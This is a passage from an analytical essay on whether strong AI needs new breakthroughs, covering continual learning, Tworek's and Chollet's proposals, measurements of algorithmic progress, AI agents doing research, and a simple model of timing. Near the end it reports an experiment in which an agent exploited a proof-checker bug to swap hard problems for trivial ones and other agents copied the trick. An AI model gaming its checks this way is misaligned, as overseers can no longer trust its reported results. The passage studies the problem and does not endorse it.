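Some methods try to avoid forgetting by changing only a few weights. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only those that a new fact activated much more than ordinary text did. Learning new facts this way lowered the model's score on a different set of questions by 11%. Training all the weights taught it the new facts equally well but lowered that score by 89%. This is a big improvement, but learning a list of facts is much easier than learning a job.

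Current models keep new information in the context window or in notes, which can't damage what they have already learned. But they gain only the new skills they can derive from that information, and the CL-bench results suggest that they are still poor at deriving them.

### Jerry Tworek's change of mind

Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, used to think large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was the last missing piece. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company wants architectures that scale better than transformers and learning algorithms that go beyond present training methods.

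机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with both founders, explains why Tworek changed his mind. Researchers choose the abilities they want, design training tasks for them, and test the model on similar tasks. The scores go up, but users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody trained the model for. When the model fails, the laboratory's staff collect the failures and train it again. He concludes that the laboratory is doing the learning, not the model.

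Tworek thinks that neither a longer context nor continual retraining will enable a model to learn from experience while people use it. Even a coding agent with a long context eventually has to compress or discard its record of earlier work. He wants a model whose architecture includes a way of learning during use.

Reinforcement learning would be only part of that. A footballer learns to kick by trying, watching where the ball goes and adjusting. But a mathematics student may come to understand a definition by thinking about how its parts fit together, without any reward or thousands of attempts.

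Tworek is right that present models lack this kind of learning, but it is less clear that they need it to match people's abilities. A company could retrain its model every month on what all its users had done, and the model might improve faster than any single employee. But retraining would work badly for knowledge that is private to one client or changes daily, and a lot of office work depends on such knowledge. Tworek and Anil also describe what a new architecture should do but don't propose a mechanism that others could test.

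Their plan for finding one relies on present models. In *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, a report on another interview, Tworek calls the transformer the bottleneck and says it has survived because alternatives were so expensive to try. He hopes coding agents will make those experiments cheap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a more pessimistic view, that present designs may be unable either to reach AGI or to invent the designs that could.

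### Programs that search for programs

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit programs. A network is good at quick guesses based on similar cases but unreliable when a task requires following an unfamiliar rule exactly. A program follows its rule exactly, but someone or something has to find the right program first. Chollet proposes that a computer search for it, using a network to guide the search.

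For a puzzle with coloured grids, the building blocks might be 100 simple operations, such as "find the largest shape" or "reflect it". There are 10 billion ways to put five of these in a row. If a trained network picks the five most promising operations at each step, only 3,125 programs remain. The computer runs each one on the puzzle's examples and keeps those that solve them all. But if the network leaves out an operation that the puzzle requires, the search can't succeed.

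A simple version of this worked quite well in 2024. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC puzzle and chose among them by checking which worked on the examples. He solved half the puzzles in a public set this way, although GPT-4o did very badly on the test when it answered directly.

Many AI researchers seem to agree with Chollet about explicit rules. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought human-like reasoning would depend heavily on symbolic methods. But a language model that writes code, runs it and fixes the errors already combines learned guesses with explicit programs. So most of this missing piece may already exist, at least for problems where a computer can check the answer.

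All of these proposals are algorithms. Chollet's system would be an algorithm that finds other algorithms, LeWorldModel trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip, and a model that kept learning after its initial training would still update its weights by a fixed procedure. None of these designs needs a neuromorphic chip or a new computing model. If LeCun, Tworek or Chollet is right, that would not support premise 2, that intelligence is not algorithmic, because all three are trying to build intelligence on digital computers.

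### Extending present designs

Whether these proposals would be breakthroughs depends partly on how one defines a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues describe the present approach as training a large transformer on human data, adjusting it in several further stages and then freezing its weights. They count longer memory, more computing while a model works on a problem, and better internal world models as evolutions of this approach, and think some of these will be necessary for AGI. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures, which they expect mainly if the present approach stops improving. By their definition, much of what critics say is missing could arrive without a paradigm shift.

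Few people who expect present designs to be enough think a bigger language model alone would be sufficient. *Position* (2026) cites some who came close to that view. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2022 that scaling data, compute and parameters could produce an agent that can do a large number of tasks. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Position* accepts that scaling works but argues that each improvement is getting harder, and it recommends building systems of AI agents instead.

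The best argument for extending present designs is that doing so has worked so far. Reinforcement learning turned models that predicted text into models that solve hard mathematical problems, and tools and notes let them work for many hours. In each case, developers added something to a transformer instead of replacing it. Similar additions might fix the remaining weaknesses, at least where success is easy to check.

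The companies' commitment to transformers is weaker evidence, because they would probably stick with transformers even if a better design existed. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that companies won't risk a new design while language models keep improving with scale.

Even the heads of the leading companies disagree about how close human-level AI is. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said AI is already beginning to move past human level.

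Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, though not with systems built exactly like today's, and thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. He listed the missing abilities as learning from a few examples, learning continually, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

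All of them have a financial interest in being right. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis run companies that sell language models, and LeCun and Tworek have started companies to build something else.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) goes further than Hassabis and lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from law, economics and anthropology as well as computing. Bakshi argues that no single advance in architecture could meet them all, because they belong to different levels of description and can't be reduced to one another. But one change can have effects at several levels. The evolution of the human brain eventually led to language, law and markets, although nobody can translate contract law into statements about neurons.

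Some of the disagreement between the company heads is about what counts as AGI. Amodei predicts what work AI will do, and AI could do much of that work while lacking some human abilities. Hassabis requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He wouldn't be satisfied by a machine that proved other people's famous conjectures but never came up with an important one of its own.

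## If a breakthrough is needed, does that put strong AI far away?

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but gives it an even chance of arriving within the decade. Many sceptics would agree about the breakthroughs but reject the date, because they assume anything requiring a breakthrough must be far off. People have reasoned this way about AI for decades, so we can compare their predictions with what happened.

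### Obstacles that people named earlier

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of early AI forecasts repeats Hans Moravec's claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1978 McCarthy was less hopeful. Guillén Torres reports in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy said success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project's funding.

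But McCarthy didn't conclude that success was far away. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) records him saying that somebody might have a brilliant idea any day, and that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein". He thought it more likely, though, that AI would resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

The psychologist McClelland (2009), in *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, gave a more detailed account of what machines lacked. He described a bridge player who has what looks like an easy hand but notices that another expert is still standing there watching. The player concludes that the hand must contain a trap, looks for it and avoids it. No program of the time could use a clue like this from outside the game. A program with a rule to consider everything in the room would have kept searching forever.

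McClelland estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁸ multiplications a second, a thousand times what the fastest computers could then do, and expected computers to get there before 2030. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022. He didn't think speed would be enough, and listed four other kinds of progress that machines would need:

| What McClelland thought was needed | What happened |
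|---|---|
| A theory of what information the world offers and how best to use it | Systems improved a great deal without one |
| Better algorithms and internal representations | Large neural networks learned their own representations |
| A new cognitive architecture, probably on brain-like chips | The transformer arrived, on ordinary digital graphics chips |
| An understanding of how upbringing, culture and education shape the mind | Developers trained models on human writing instead |

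*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the field managed without the theory. Developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so its performance can improve even if nobody understands why. Anything that someone can describe in words, including the bridge player's clue, can now go into a language model's context and affect its answer. The model may still miss a clue that nobody thought to describe.

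In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that AI had no known path to general intelligence. The main obstacle, in his view, was abduction, which means guessing an explanation for what one observes. Someone who sees a wet street, for example, might guess that it has rained or that a pipe has burst. The Next Web (2021) quotes him as saying that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" which hypotheses are plausible. He thought AI researchers had largely neglected this ability, and Tech Monitor reports that he warned the field could soon stall.

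In a 2021 talk covered by Mind Matters, Larson also cited computers' difficulty with pronouns as evidence that they would never think. In "The singers disappointed the audience because they had expected more", a reader knows at once that "they" means the audience, but computers had been surprisingly bad at working this out. Researchers had mostly overcome this obstacle before he spoke. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a network that correctly answered about 90% of a standard set of questions about such pronouns.

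The field didn't stall either. Abduction is harder to assess. When Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, it picked a promising idea from a practically endless supply, which is what Larson said machines couldn't do. Yet the newest models do no better than chance at judging which of two research proposals is more promising. Larson was right that progress wasn't inevitable, and strong AI still hasn't arrived. But most of the specific obstacles he and McClelland named have been at least partly overcome within 5 to 17 years.

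In an interview for Farsight's *Is artificial intelligence a myth*, Larson recalls thinking in 2005 that computers could not become as smart as people within 20 years without "some major unexpected scientific breakthrough". But if the breakthrough is unexpected, nobody can know that it will come late.

### What counts as revolutionary

A breakthrough could be a new computing model, a new AI design or a new way of training an existing design. Four advances that people often call breakthroughs compare as follows:

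| Advance | What was new | What it needed from computers |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (widely known from 1986) | The training method | Far more speed than anyone had, for large networks |
| AlexNet (2012) | Mostly the scale, plus some refinements to an old design | Two graphics chips |
| The transformer (2017) | The AI design | Chips that do many calculations at once |
| Reasoning models (2024) | The training method | A large model that could already solve some hard problems |

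None of the four changed the computing model. AlexNet barely changed the design. It used backpropagation and a kind of network from the 1980s, but it had over a million labelled photographs and enough computing power to learn from them. *AI Generations* (2025) argues that ideas were the limiting factor in AI's early decades, and that deep learning's later success depended on them.

The transformer suited the hardware. Before 2017, most language models used a network called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, so each step depends on the one before. A transformer in training can process all the tokens in a passage at once, so it can use thousands of small processors in parallel.

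Reasoning models learn by trial and error, which works only if they sometimes succeed. This method would therefore probably have failed with the small models of 2018.

AlexNet came 26 years after backpropagation, but ChatGPT came only five years after the transformer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within a year, models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These three cases were picked with hindsight, so they don't establish a trend. But the first delay was long largely because the hardware wasn't ready, and a new idea today could be tried in enormous data centres that are already running.

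### A few big ideas or many small ones?

If progress came mostly from small improvements, strong AI might not need a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues think that many incremental changes account for most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency, though they cite another paper for this and don't measure it themselves. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an older study that supports their view. That study, by Katja Grace in 2013, looked at chess, Go and several other fields, and found that improvements tended to be small and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years.

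Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, while the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

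They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is the compute used in training. Because of this small difference in the exponents, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

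Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text (the Chinchilla result) | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

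The total depends on extrapolating to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The ranking is more certain than the figures, because the two big changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

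These findings can be reconciled with a smooth curve. Suppose researchers make one big discovery whose advantage grows with compute, and then only train larger models every year. Efficiency measured against the old method will rise smoothly, as if they were steadily making small discoveries. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

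Small changes probably did matter more in some areas. Gundlach and colleagues didn't study image recognition, where much of the older evidence comes from. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better training data and many minor improvements could explain the gap. Their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and some of the small changes they tested make training more reliable without saving compute.

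Two changes seem to have produced most of the gain in training language models. One, the transformer, was a new design, while the other corrected a mistake about how to divide the available computing power. A change can therefore be very important without being revolutionary.

Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an idea like the transformer may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and that an even better one might look worse than existing methods until someone tries it at great expense. The missing breakthrough could be an idea that has already been published but that nobody has tested on a large enough scale.

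### Can AI find the missing ideas?

AI systems have already discovered useful algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1%. That saves more money than it cost to find, but it isn't a new AI design.

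Other researchers have let AI agents do something closer to ordinary AI research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model, with only a weaker model to supervise it, to match one trained on the correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the gap after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

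In August 2026, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method on a small model for about half an hour and shared their results. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

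The comparison favoured the agents in several ways. The agents could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea scored zero under the study's rules, so any agent score above zero would beat them.

The agents also invented very little. For the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents produced some that the judge rated much more novel than the human ideas. These matched or beat the usual methods on the main tests but had mixed results in a separate audit. Agents can apparently be more original when required to be, although the evidence covers only two behaviours and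 relies on another language model's judgement of novelty.

Most importantly, every method received a score within about an hour. The search for a new AI design often lacks a test that quick and reliable. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of the best ideas appear only at large scale, then half-hour experiments on small models are a poor way to find them. Agents can generate thousands of candidates, but someone has to choose the few that deserve an expensive trial, and current models are bad at judging research proposals.

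Even a much better algorithm might not improve AI immediately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if developers have enough compute to exploit them. In that case, automated research could produce much better algorithms, but AI would not become more capable until developers had more chips.

### When research gets harder

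Genewein and colleagues treat a paradigm shift as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence and think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Much of what they write about obstacles on this route also applies to reaching AGI.

One obstacle is that discoveries tend to require more research effort as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training 18 times as many people takes years, but running 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher would take little more than one year of growth in effective compute. They conclude that this obstacle may be minor, though experiments would still take time and factories would still have to make the chips.

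This reply works only if AI can already do the research. If present systems lack the originality to find the missing idea, a million copies may lack it too, and the breakthrough would have to come before AI could do the research meant to produce it. Genewein and colleagues answer that less capable systems can still speed up human researchers. That is plausible, since agents already write code and run experiments, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that AI can replace those researchers.

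Another possible obstacle is that AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, a coauthor of the report, calls this the abstraction barrier. The report gives the example of a model trained only on science from before Newton, which it says probably couldn't work out general relativity. That is probably true, but no one alive before Newton could have done it either. The next AI breakthrough may not require such a leap. The transformer, for example, was a new arrangement of existing parts, including attention, which dates from 2014.

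The evaluation problem seems more serious to me than either of these first suggests, because it gets worse as AI improves.

 

Automated research needs a score to optimise, and agents that optimise a flawed score hard enough find its flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Nobody yet has a score for general intelligence that agents could not exploit in a similar way.

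### From a breakthrough to a date

A simple model shows how little the need for a breakthrough implies about timing. Suppose that breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that strong AI follows as soon as the last one arrives:

| Assumption | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, average wait of 3 years | 4 months | 2 years | 7 years |
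| One breakthrough, average wait of 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| Two in succession, average wait of 10 years each | 5 years | 17 years | 39 years |
| One breakthrough, average wait of 30 years | 3 years | 21 years | 69 years |

In every row, strong AI is assumed to need a breakthrough, but the median ranges from 2 to 21 years. A sceptic who argues that strong AI won't come soon because it needs a breakthrough must also argue that such breakthroughs are rare or that strong AI needs many of them.

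The past gives only a rough idea of how often breakthroughs happen. The four advances discussed earlier came between 1986 and 2024, or about one a decade, but the rate depends on which advances are counted. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s without reaching the goal, which is a fair reason for caution, although for most of those years computers were too slow for researchers to tell which ideas worked. The field now has far more people, money and computing power, but the remaining problems may be harder.

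Someone who doesn't know which row is right should spread their forecast across all of them. This makes both very early and very late dates more likely than in a forecast that extends current trends. McCarthy did something like this in the early 1970s. He thought AI needed at least one stroke of genius, and estimated the wait at five to five hundred years.

The outlook is different if strong AI needs a new computing model. New AI designs and training methods have appeared several times in the last 40 years, but nobody has built a machine that can compute anything beyond what the machine Turing described in 1936 can. Anyone who accepts premise 2 therefore has good reason to expect a long wait, and perhaps an endless one. That reason doesn't apply to people who hold only the weaker version of the sceptical argument.
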